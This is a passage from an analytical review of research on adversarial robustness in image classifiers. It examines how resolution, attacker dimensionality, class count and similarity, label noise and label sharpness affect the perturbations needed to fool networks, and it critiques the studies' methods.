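Resizing also changes how well a network suits its images. When Pan and Zufelt trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on resized images, none got above 65% accuracy, so they started from the weights of the 32-pixel network instead. They suspect that the resulting networks fitted the new sizes badly and were therefore more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started most of their networks from weights learned on ImageNet photographs, and those weights may also suit some resolutions better than others.

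Their CLIP model is a partial check on whether larger images are easier to attack only because the network has more inputs, since it resizes every image to 224 pixels before processing it. On Food-30, the MSE needed to fool the undefended version still fell 6.5-fold as image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, so the number of inputs can't be the only cause. The larger images had more detail, and detail that helps a classifier may also be easy to disturb.

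In any of these experiments, a network can seem more robust than it is if the attack misses smaller perturbations. On VegSeed, fooling the adversarially trained EfficientNet took an MSE of 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at a width of 64 pixels but only 6.78 × 10⁻⁵ at 128, a tenfold drop. The MSE for ResNet-50 fell 2.4-fold over the same step. The attack may have missed smaller perturbations for EfficientNet at 64 pixels, and the MSE measured there accounts for much of the 15-fold drop on VegSeed.

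### Limiting the attacker to some of the pixels

Another way to study dimension is to restrict the attacker and leave the images and the network unchanged. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let PGD change only a random selection of pixel values, or move only along a random set of directions. They drew a new selection for each image and tested networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

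The success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity,

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

where dim X is the number of pixel values, dim V the number of dimensions the attacker controls, and p the norm of the budget ε. For L∞, q is 1, and for L2 it is 2. An attacker who controls a quarter of the pixel values thus needs four times the L∞ budget or twice the L2 budget for the same success rate. With 1% of the values, the factors are 100 and 10. The L2 version agrees with the earlier square-root law for random subspaces, and Godfrey and colleagues extended the law to other norms and to success rates at a given budget.

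The law can be derived from a linear classifier. The smallest Lp perturbation that reaches a flat boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the Lq norm of the weights that the attacker can use. A random share s of the weights has about s^(1/q) times the full norm, so the perturbation must be about 1/s^(1/q) times as large. The law also fitted deep networks closely, which Godfrey and colleagues take as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly near each image. It fits less well for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

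Success rates dropped markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. These dimensions were chosen at random, and an attacker who chose the most sensitive pixels would need a smaller budget than the law predicts.

The law doesn't predict what happens when an image changes size. An attacker who can alter more of the pixels in an image of fixed size has more ways to change the label, while the distances between classes stay the same. Enlarging the image by copying pixels adds just as many ways to attack, but it also increases the L2 distance between classes, and the RMS change needed to fool the best possible classifier stays the same.

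## Experiments that change the classes

Researchers can also keep the images and change the classes, either by adding, merging or splitting classes or by shuffling the labels. The same photograph of a cat can belong to a class of cats, a class of animals or a class of unrelated things. These changes test multimodality and class resemblance more directly than altering pixels does, but they nearly always change other things too.

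### Digits, objects and blends of the two

Kunhardt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on blends of the two. Each blended image is the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a photograph, and the network had to name either the digit or the object. They used LeNet (a small convolutional network), the much deeper ResNet-50 and a network with a single hidden layer of 7,500 neurons. For every combination of architecture, images and task, they trained 20 networks, reusing the same 20 sets of starting weights. Their metric R is accuracy under attack, here averaged over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3, as a share of clean accuracy.

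| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blends, naming the digit | Blends, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.10 | about 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| One hidden layer | 0.31 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.023 |

R was four to nine times as high on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. On the blends it was about three to six times as high for digits as for objects, even though both tasks used the same kind of image. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the images and the task each affect robustness.

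The evidence about the task is stronger. When the task was to name the digit, R was about half as high on the blends as on MNIST in all three architectures. This drop doesn't show that a cluttered background matters, because averaging a digit with a photograph halves the digit's contrast, which would roughly halve the minimal perturbations even if the photograph were plain grey.

For objects, R fell less between CIFAR-10 and the blends, partly because it had little room to fall. The smallest nonzero budget was 0.0125, so the trapezoid rule gives an R of at least 0.021 even for a network that misclassifies every image at that budget. The value of 0.023 is just above this minimum.

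The digit and object tasks on the blended images are equally multimodal in one sense, because either set of labels sorts the 100 combinations of digit and object into ten classes of ten. Yet their robustness differs at least threefold. A likelier reason than multimodality is that the digit classes differ more strongly from each other than the object classes do. A blended pixel is at least 0.5 where the digit has full ink and at most 0.5 where it has none, while the object is visible only as a photograph at half contrast. However, pictures of cats vary more than handwritten 3s do, so the object classes may still be more multimodal within each combination.

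Kunhardt and colleagues attacked only with FGSM, which they thought sufficient because it fooled their undefended networks. FGSM overestimates the perturbation size needed to fool a network, and by an amount that varies between datasets, so the order of the conditions is more trustworthy than the ratios between their perturbation sizes.

Earlier training on the other dataset had little effect on R. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then MNIST had R values of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.32 in the three architectures, close to the values for MNIST alone. Networks trained on MNIST and then CIFAR-10 had values of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.03.

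### Adding classes

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues trained nine MNIST classifiers, starting with only the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit for each new classifier. Accuracy under FGSM fell as the number of classes grew. It also fell when they fixed the training set at 10,000 images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the trend. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend, with some random variation, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

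Part of this decline occurs because every new class gives an untargeted attack another way to succeed, even if the boundaries between the old classes stay where they were. Adding the digits in order also introduces similar classes, since the last digit added is 9, which looks like both 4 and 7. The trend agrees with the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, though they note that some earlier bounds implied the opposite.

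Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attack to Defense* that the direction of the effect depends on the attack. They tested 12 networks on each of ImageNet (1,000 classes), CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 with black-box attacks, which see only a classifier's outputs. They measured noise as one minus the structural similarity between the original and attacked images. SimBA needed more noise on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, while HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack needed less.

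Juraev and colleagues attribute the SimBA result to the number of classes, since a small perturbation is more likely to reach a neighbouring class when there are 1,000 of them. But the study is weak evidence about class count, because the ImageNet images are 224 pixels across and the CIFAR images 32, and this difference could produce both results. SimBA takes steps of a fixed size along one direction at a time, and a single step disturbs a larger share of a small image. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack start from a heavily altered image and work back towards the original, which takes longer with more pixels. The experiment stopped HopSkipJump after 20 iterations and the Boundary Attack after 1,000.

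### Adding similar or dissimilar classes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, separately varied the number of classes and how similar they were. They started from RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and annotated with 18 visual attributes. They then added five or ten classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. A language model proposed the new classes, and the researchers measured the distances between classes using a ResNet-50's features.

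They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the attributes and then derives the class from them. The test images came from a generator. Zhang, Hu and colleagues added random noise to its latent vector and recorded how often the predicted class changed. At a noise size of 0.5, the results were:

| Classes added to the original ten | ResNet-50 | Concept bottleneck model |
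|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 dissimilar | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 dissimilar | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 similar | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 similar | 9.9% | 7.4% |

For ResNet-50, adding similar classes led to 11 to 17 times as many changed predictions as adding the same number of dissimilar ones. Adding ten classes instead of five didn't increase the rate of changed predictions. For DenseNet-161, another standard network, the rate was 9.1% with ten similar classes and 0.2% with ten dissimilar ones.

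Zhang, Hu and colleagues call class similarity the dominant factor in the gap between the two kinds of model. Their figures suggest that it also matters more than class count for robustness to this noise. However, the noise is random and changes the picture's content through the generator, whereas an adversarial pixel perturbation is chosen to do the most damage. The study doesn't measure how small an adversarial perturbation could be and still fool the model.

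The pattern can also reverse. Another test switched attributes on or off inside the generator. When five of the 18 attributes were switched, DenseNet-161 changed its prediction more often in the task with ten similar classes than in the task with dissimilar classes (9.5% against 5.3%). When ten were switched, it changed its prediction far more often in the task with dissimilar classes (35.5% against 14.1%).

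Li, Fan and colleagues tested resemblance with pixel perturbations, on three datasets of 11 classes each:

- "Style" classes contain the same photographs with different editing effects, so images of different classes are often closer than images of the same class.
- "Content" classes are ordinary ImageNet categories.
- "Band" classes are random noise, with pixel values from 0 to 23 in the first class, 24 to 47 in the second, and so on.

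A ResNet-50 trained on each task was least robust to FGSM on the styles and most robust on the bands. The ratio of between-class to within-class distance puts the tasks in the same order. Because the tasks differ in almost every respect, a variation on the bands is more useful. Robustness fell as the researchers made neighbouring bands overlap, although the number of classes and the kind of image stayed the same.

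*DAFA* (2024) finds that similar neighbouring classes also make a class less robust in adversarial training. Attacked images of cats, for example, are far more likely to be classified as dogs than as something dissimilar.

### Merging and splitting classes

CIFAR-100 allows a direct test of multimodality because each image has a fine label and a coarse one, and each of the 20 coarse classes contains five fine classes. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, trained one ResNet-50 on the coarse labels and another on the fine labels. To get a coarse prediction from the second network, they added up its scores for the fine classes within each coarse class. Under PGD attack, the network trained on fine labels made fewer coarse errors at every perturbation budget.

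They also tried a toy problem in which each of two classes consists of points in several separate discs in a plane. Giving every disc its own label during training moved the boundary farther from the points than using two labels did, though adversarial training moved it farther still. Li and colleagues also found, in their study of feature averaging, that training with ten labels gave more robustness than training with two. All these label comparisons used ordinary training.

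In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found the opposite when they used adversarial training. They chose one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and trained networks that differed only in how they labelled the other nine. The simplest network had two labels, "dog" and "other". The next had "dog", "cat" and "other", and the last had all ten classes. They then tested every network on telling dogs from everything else. An attack counted only if it made the network mistake a dog for something else, or something else for a dog. Making it mistake a cat for an airplane didn't count, so the extra labels gave the attacker no extra ways to succeed.

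Over 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose, and smaller perturbations fooled the ten-label network. Reducing ten labels to six improved robustness only a little, but reducing them to four or two improved it a lot. The two-label network was the most robust, even though its "other" class combined nine kinds of object.

Qian and colleagues then combined ten two-label networks, one per class, into a ten-class classifier. Under 20-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for a single ResNet-18. With a smaller architecture, the figures were 55.4% and 47.4%. The combined classifier has about ten times as many parameters, but size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since a single ResNet-50 did no better than a single ResNet-18.

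The two sets of results can both be right. If separate labels help by preventing feature averaging, they would help less under adversarial training, which already counters much of that averaging. They may also do harm, because adversarial training on ten labels partly trains the network to defend boundaries that don't affect the test result, such as the one between cats and airplanes, whereas the two-label network trains only against the attacks used in the test.

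This explanation is untested. Sanyal and colleagues didn't repeat their CIFAR-100 comparison with adversarial training. Qian and colleagues trained ordinary networks but measured only their accuracy on clean images, which rose slightly with more labels. The groupings also differ, because CIFAR-100's coarse classes combine related things, while "other" combines whatever is left.

### Random and wrong labels

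Randomly shuffling a dataset's labels makes its classes as multimodal as possible. In CIFAR-10, each shuffled class contains about 500 training images of every kind of object, and an image's nearest neighbour has a different label about 90% of the time. Almost every image is then its own cluster. Shuffling has the advantage of leaving the images, the number of classes and the chance level unchanged, but it destroys class separation because near-identical images can now have different labels.

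Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, trained one ResNet-50 on the real CIFAR-10 labels and another on shuffled ones. He then searched for a single perturbation that would give each of 128 images its own chosen wrong label. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack, and one perturbation could redirect more images.

The outcome here is the number of redirected images, which is different from the size of a minimal perturbation. Fort's rough model links that number to how finely a network divides the space around an image. If N regions with confident labels surround each image and there are C classes, one perturbation can redirect about

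$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\log C}$$

images. With ten classes, each additional image implies ten times as many regions. A more finely divided space probably has boundaries closer to the images, but the count doesn't measure that distance.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a share of the MNIST training images and trained networks on the full set. As that share grew, the error rate under PGD attacks at fixed perturbation budgets rose much faster than the error rate on clean images. A mislabelled image is a tiny cluster of one class inside another, and a network that memorises it also misclassifies a region around it that attacks can reach.

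They also prove a version of this for data that lie in small balls of radius ρ, each containing one class. If the classifier has memorised a mislabelled training image in a ball, every other image in that ball is at most 2ρ from an image the classifier gets wrong. When the training set is large, even a low rate of label noise is likely to put a mislabelled image in every ball. With 100 equally probable balls and 1% of labels flipped, about 76,000 training images give a 95% chance of this.

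Adversarial training prevents some of this memorising. With random labels on 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised part. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also tend not to fit rare but correctly labelled images, which lowers their accuracy on unperturbed images.

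Removing isolated images may have a similar benefit. Li, Fan and colleagues removed every CIFAR-10 training image that ten small networks all misclassified. The network trained on the remaining images was more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. The removed images might belong to small outlying clusters, or they might be mislabeled.

### An experiment to isolate multimodality

Merging classes raises chance accuracy and leaves the attacker fewer wrong labels to aim for. It often raises clean accuracy, since confusions within a merged class no longer count as errors. These changes can make a classifier look more robust while its classes become more multimodal.

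Regrouping the same images into the same number of equally sized classes avoids those problems but creates another. Regrouping doesn't change the total spread of the images, which is the sum of the spread within classes and the spread between class means, so any regrouping that increases the spread within classes also brings their means closer together.

A cleaner experiment would keep one pair of objects fixed and change only the other objects in their classes. For example, a two-class task could always have sunflowers in class A and roses in class B, with the same training images of each. Researchers would train networks with zero, one, four or nine other kinds of object added to each class, choosing kinds that look unlike the flowers and unlike each other. They would attack only the sunflowers and roses, use only test images that every network classifies correctly, and measure minimal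 perturbations with a strong attack such as Carlini-Wagner. The chance level, the test images and the nearest opposing kind would be the same for every network.

If a network averages its clusters as in the idealised linear case, increasing the total number of kinds from two to 20 should reduce the minimal perturbation to √(2/20), or about 32%, of its original size. Replacing the roses with buses, while keeping the number of kinds fixed, would test the effect of resemblance separately.

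Two more comparisons would help identify the mechanism. The first would give every kind its own label but count an attack only if it crosses between A and B, as Qian and colleagues did. Under the averaging theory, this should restore most of the lost robustness. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be the harder task or the larger training set. The second would repeat everything with adversarial training. The theory predicts that the number of kinds would then have a smaller effect, and the results of Qian and colleagues suggest that the extra labels would hurt.

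## Comparisons of existing datasets and classes

Some researchers measure a property of several existing datasets without changing the images or classes, attack networks trained on each dataset, and check whether the property correlates with vulnerability. Because datasets differ in many ways at once, others compare classes within one dataset, where all the images have the same resolution and pixel scale.

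### Label sharpness

A breast scan with a small tumour can look almost the same as a healthy one, while a photograph of a ship rarely looks like a frog. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, proposed label sharpness as a measure of how alike images with different labels can be. For a dataset with the labels 0 and 1, they estimate it as

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\|x_j-x_k\|_2},$$

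where x is an image and y its label. The maximum runs over all pairs in a random sample of 1,000 images, half from each class.

Two images with the same label contribute zero to this formula, and two with different labels contribute one divided by their distance. So for two classes,

$$\hat K = \frac{1}{\min_{y_j \ne y_k}\|x_j-x_k\|_2}.$$

Label sharpness is the inverse of class separation, measured in L2 distance on a sample of the dataset. If the closest two images with different labels are 20 apart, label sharpness is 0.05. It shares the main weakness of class separation, which is that a single pair of images determines its value.

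Konz and Mazurowski also derive a link between label sharpness and robustness. They start from an earlier theorem about networks whose output changes by at most K_f per unit of distance. If the correct class leads the others by a margin M, no perturbation smaller than M/(√2 K_f) can change the predicted label. They then prove that K_f approaches the label sharpness as the training set grows. The guaranteed robust radius is therefore inversely proportional to the label sharpness, which makes it proportional to the distance between the closest images with different labels. Apart from the constant, this is much the same guarantee as in the separation theorem of Yang and colleagues.

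The argument is weakest where it replaces K_f with the label sharpness. The proof of that step covers only pairs of natural images, and a footnote excludes adversarially perturbed ones, but the earlier theorem requires the output to change slowly in every direction around an image. A network's output can change slowly between natural images and still change steeply in directions where no natural images lie. The result therefore describes how robust a sufficiently smooth network would be, and ordinary training doesn't usually produce such a network.

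### Medical and natural images

Konz and Mazurowski tested the link on seven radiology datasets and four natural ones (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST). The radiology datasets contain MRI scans of the brain, breast and prostate, CT scans of the brain, and X-rays of the chest, the knee, and other bones and joints. Every task had two classes. They resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained six networks, three ResNets and three VGGs (an older type), on between 500 and 1,750 images. They then attacked the networks with FGSM, using L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and recorded how much the attack raised the loss, the error score that training reduces.

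The table gives the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Network | All 11 datasets, 1/255 | All 11, 8/255 | Medical only, 1/255 | Medical only, 8/255 | Natural only, 1/255 | Natural only, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.47 |
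| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| VGG-16 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.66 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.24 | −0.66 |

The correlation is always positive over all 11 datasets, as the theory predicts, but always negative among the natural datasets. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between the medical and natural datasets. The medical datasets have sharper labels, and networks trained on them typically degrade more under attack, but any other difference between radiology and natural images could also cause the greater degradation.

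Eleven datasets are also a small sample. If each counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and for 0.18 it runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. With only four natural datasets, the interval covers almost every possible value, so the negative correlations there don't show that sharper labels help. The six networks all learned from the same 11 datasets, so their results aren't six independent confirmations.

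The study removes several confounds by using the same training set sizes, number of classes and final image size for every dataset. But CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels contain much less detail than a real 224-pixel scan, and some tasks were harder than others before any attack. With 1,000 training images, ResNet-18 had a loss of 1.35 on chest X-rays and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. FGSM is also a weak attack, and the rise in loss depends on how confident a network is as well as on how close its decision boundary is.

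Konz and Mazurowski say it is difficult to establish that label sharpness is why networks generalise less well on medical images, and that other factors may contribute. The same applies to robustness. They later added a dataset of skin photographs, whose label sharpness was at the upper end of the natural range. Its vulnerability was between that of the medical and natural groups for some networks, and close to that of the natural group for others.

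How researchers select images also affects label sharpness. In the brain and breast MRI datasets, a slice counts as healthy if it is at least five slices away from any slice with a tumour. Nearby slices look alike, so requiring ten slices instead of five would probably lower label sharpness, even with the same disease and scanner.

In another experiment, Konz and Mazurowski labelled brain CT scans either for any kind of haemorrhage or for epidural haemorrhage only. The label sharpness was 0.00021 for the general task and 0.000145 for the epidural one, and all six networks were more accurate on the epidural task. They didn't attack these networks. Doing so would be a cleaner test, because it would compare two levels of label sharpness with the scanner, resolution and colour format held fixed.

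### The pixel scale behind the published values

Label sharpness was typically about 0.0001 for the natural datasets and 0.00025 for the medical ones. These values imply that the closest images with different labels are 10,000 and 4,000 apart. But the paper describes images scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart (the distance from pure black to pure white), so label sharpness can't be lower than 0.0026.

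A scale from 0 to 255 would explain the discrepancy. The two distances would then equal about 39 and 16 on the 0-to-1 scale, or an RMS difference of about 0.10 per value for a colour image and 0.07 for a greyscale one. Those are plausible distances for the most similar pair in a sample. Resizing doesn't explain the discrepancy, because although Konz and Mazurowski also measured label sharpness at sizes up to 512 pixels across, the largest possible distance at that size is still only 887 on the 0-to-1 scale.

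The published values therefore probably come from pixels on the 0-to-255 scale. The usage example on the paper's project page loads CIFAR-10 on the 0-to-1 scale and prints label sharpness to three decimal places, so a value of 0.0001 would appear as zero. Anyone who follows the example will get values that aren't comparable with the published ones. The scale doesn't affect the correlations as long as it was the same for every dataset.

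Colour channels are a more serious problem for the comparison. The main results use each dataset's original number of channels, and radiology images are greyscale. Copying a grey image into three identical channels multiplies every distance by √3, which would lower a label sharpness of 0.00025 to 0.00014. The medical datasets would then have 1.4 times the typical natural value instead of 2.5, although the images would look the same. Konz and Mazurowski report similar results when every image has three channels, but this arithmetic implies a narrower gap.

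### Adversarial and random perturbations on four datasets

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how much larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to change a label. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a German traffic-sign dataset (GTSRB) into two-class tasks and trained a small network on each. They also used two pretrained ImageNet networks with all 1,000 classes.

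For each image that a gradient attack could fool, they noted the L2 length of the adversarial perturbation. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to five or ten times that length, and counted the image as flipped if any one of them changed the label. The figures for the two-class tasks are medians over several pairs of classes:

| Dataset | Pixel values | Images the attack fooled | Of those, flipped by noise up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
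|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | Not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | Not measured | 1.4% |

Random noise was least effective on ImageNet and most effective on Fashion-MNIST, which agrees with the square-root law for flat boundaries. When the task was to tell CIFAR-10 airplanes from cats, even noise that changed some pixels by more than the full brightness range rarely fooled the network.

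The sizes of the differences don't fit a flat boundary. If the boundaries were flat, 2,000 attempts per image with noise ten times as long as the minimal perturbation should flip more than 99% of the Fashion-MNIST images but only about 0.003% of the CIFAR-10 images. The observed shares were 57% for Fashion-MNIST and 41% for CIFAR-10. An imperfect attack could account for the CIFAR-10 figure, because the prediction would rise to over 99% if the perturbations it found were twice as long as necessary. The Fashion-MNIST figure is lower than predicted, so it needs another explanation, such as boundaries that curve away from the images.

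These figures can't be used to rank the datasets by how close their classes are, because the prediction is so sensitive to the quality of the attack. The attack's success rate can't be used either. For any classifier that uses both labels, some perturbation changes the label it assigns to each image, so a failed attack only means that the search stopped before finding one. The ImageNet networks also differ from the rest in architecture, number of classes and image size, which confounds the comparison.

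Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images. Even large amounts of noise only slightly reduced the networks' vulnerability to attack, and accuracy fell considerably.

### Satellite and aerial photographs

Training set size is a likely confound whenever researchers use existing datasets unaltered. In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) to attack networks that classify overhead images of scenes such as beaches, harbours and runways. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was at least fairly confident in the right label before the attack and in the wrong label afterwards.

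| Dataset | Classes | Training images | ResNet-50 fooled, FGSM | ResNet-50 fooled, BIM | InceptionV1 fooled, FGSM | InceptionV1 fooled, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 21 | 1,345 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| CLRS | 25 | 9,600 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| NWPU | 45 | 20,160 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

(The paper prints 0.37% and 11.11% for InceptionV1 on NWPU. The table uses the paper's counts, 28 and 94 fooled images out of 25,200.)

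Chen and colleagues conclude that datasets with more varied features protect against attack, because ResNet-50 was far more vulnerable on the small UCM dataset. But InceptionV1 was hardly vulnerable on any of the datasets, and it was most vulnerable on CLRS. On UCM, changing the network made a difference of more than 85 percentage points, which is larger than any difference between the datasets.

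The ResNet-50 results could also be due to the amount of training data. NWPU has 15 times as many training images as UCM, and ResNet-50's clean test accuracy was 90% on NWPU and 79% on UCM. Training on a random 1,345 images from each dataset would remove this difference, but NWPU would then have fewer images per class than UCM because it has more classes.

### Distances between pairs of digits

Pairs of classes within one dataset allow a fairer comparison. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) used the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on a LeNet network to measure the perturbation needed to turn each MNIST digit into each of the other nine. Their pixel values ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, which gives the same distances as a scale from 0 to 1.

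The perturbation size averaged 2.28 over all pairs of digits, ranging from 1.21 for the easiest change of label to 3.84 for the hardest, which is 3.2 times as large. These values varied little across 100 trained copies of the network, with standard deviations of 0.03 for the mean and about 0.1 each for the minimum and maximum.

The choice of digits mattered more than the network settings. Burkard and Lagesse varied the settings one at a time, including the activation function, filter size and training algorithm. The average distance ranged from 1.60, for a network whose filters moved two pixels at a time instead of one, to 2.63, for a network trained with half of each image randomly blanked out. This 1.6-fold range is half as wide as the range between pairs of digits in the standard network.

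They expected distances to follow visual similarity, with a 3 closer to an 8 than to a 4. The spread is consistent with this, but some of it may come from the particular images used. To save computing time, they represented each digit with a single image, chosen because its distances were close to the average for 100 images of that digit. Measuring many images per pair, and plotting the results against the distance between the two classes, would test the effect of visual similarity directly.

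A spread this wide also helps to explain why targeted perturbations were so much longer than untargeted ones in the resolution experiments.

### Classes that are easy to leave but hard to enter

The perturbation needed to cross from one class to another may depend on the direction, even though the distance between two images is the same both ways. Suppose two class centres are a distance D apart and the boundary lies 0.2D from the first. Moving from the first centre to the boundary then takes a perturbation of 0.2D, and moving from the second takes 0.8D. The second class therefore looks four times as robust as the first, despite the same distance between centres.

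In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) looked for such asymmetries on CIFAR-10. Their attack can change only one pixel, by any amount, and searches for the best position and colour by trial and error. They counted how often it succeeded on three networks for each pair of original and target classes.

Cat images were often changed into dogs but hardly ever into automobiles. Most pairs of classes were about equally easy to perturb in both directions. One exception was the ship class in a network called Network in Network. Ship images were easy to change into other classes, but images of other classes were hard to change into ships. In another network, the exception was deer. Su and colleagues suggest that a class's images are easy to change if its region is long and thin, with most images near the edge. The exceptions differed between networks,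 as they point out, so the asymmetries probably depend more on where a network's boundaries lie than on the images. The same could be true of the asymmetry that Akhtar and colleagues found between airships and school buses.

These counts are a rough guide to perturbation size because the attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. The counts are also small. On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, the targeted attack succeeded in only 4% to 6% of 2,700 attempts per network, or one or two successes for each combination of classes. A larger set of altered CIFAR-10 images gave success rates of 17% to 23% and showed similar patterns.

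### Misclassification into similar classes

If similar classes are the easiest to reach, untargeted attacks should usually end in one of them. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) with 289,244 adversarial examples made from 19,025 photographs. They made each example by attacking one network and recorded the wrong label that a different network gave it. In 71% of cases, that label had been among the second network's five most likely labels for the original photograph.

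They also used ImageNet's hierarchy of categories to count how often the wrong label came from the same group as the right one. Large groups score higher by chance, so the last column gives the share expected if every wrong label were equally likely:

| Group | Classes | Wrong label in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
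| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

The rate is far above chance in every group, and it exceeds chance by the largest factor in the small groups. Crustaceans received another crustacean's label almost 60 times as often as expected by chance.

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as a successful attack. If an attack had to turn a dog into something other than a dog, only 15% of the adversarial examples from canine photographs would count. ImageNet photographs may therefore seem to need such tiny perturbations partly because so many of the dataset's classes are similar. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, so an attack on it can't succeed by changing the breed.

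These data can't show how much larger the perturbations would have to be to move an image out of the group. The PGD budget was 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255, because smaller perturbations seldom transfer from one network to another. The wrong labels also come from a network that the attack didn't use, so they may reflect which classes that network ranks second more than the direction of the perturbation.

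Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in their aerial photographs. They projected the features of a ResNet-50 into two dimensions and measured the distances between class centres. In their examples, the wrong labels were mostly among the five classes nearest to the original. But most of the attacks led to a single class, "beach", and in one case the network labelled an airplane a beach with 99.87% confidence. Evidently, it can be easy to push an image into a class that doesn't resemble its own.

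### Robustness gaps between classes

Classes in one dataset can also differ greatly in robust accuracy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 71.9% of CIFAR-10 ships under PGD but only 21.2% of cats. Training set size, resolution and colour format are the same for every class, so they can't explain the gap.

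Zhi and colleagues attribute it to uneven distances between the classes. In an ordinary network's features, cats lie closer to dogs, birds and deer than to automobiles and trucks. Under attack, the adversarially trained network most often confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another.

This is better evidence for an effect of resemblance than most comparisons between datasets, but ships and cats differ in other ways too. The network was less accurate on some classes even without an attack, which also lowers their robust accuracy. Cats may vary more in pose and background, which would make the class more multimodal or harder to learn. Su and colleagues found that ships were easy to perturb into other classes in one of their networks, so a class's robustness can depend on the network.

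The training method affects how visible differences in robustness between classes are. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The ordinary network's error rate averaged 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across classes. After adversarial training, the average was 70.3% and the standard deviation was 15.8 points.

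The inequality between classes may also exist without adversarial training. The ordinary network's average error at this budget is 94%, which leaves little room for error rates to differ between classes. Some classes might have minimal perturbations ten times as large as others and still fail almost completely. A smaller budget, or a separate robustness curve for each class, would show whether the ordinary network has such differences.

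A variant of adversarial training that also labels whether an image has been attacked cut the average error to 32.7% but left the standard deviation across classes at 15.3 points. In these results, making the network more robust overall did little to reduce the differences in error between classes.

### Compact and scattered classes of sound

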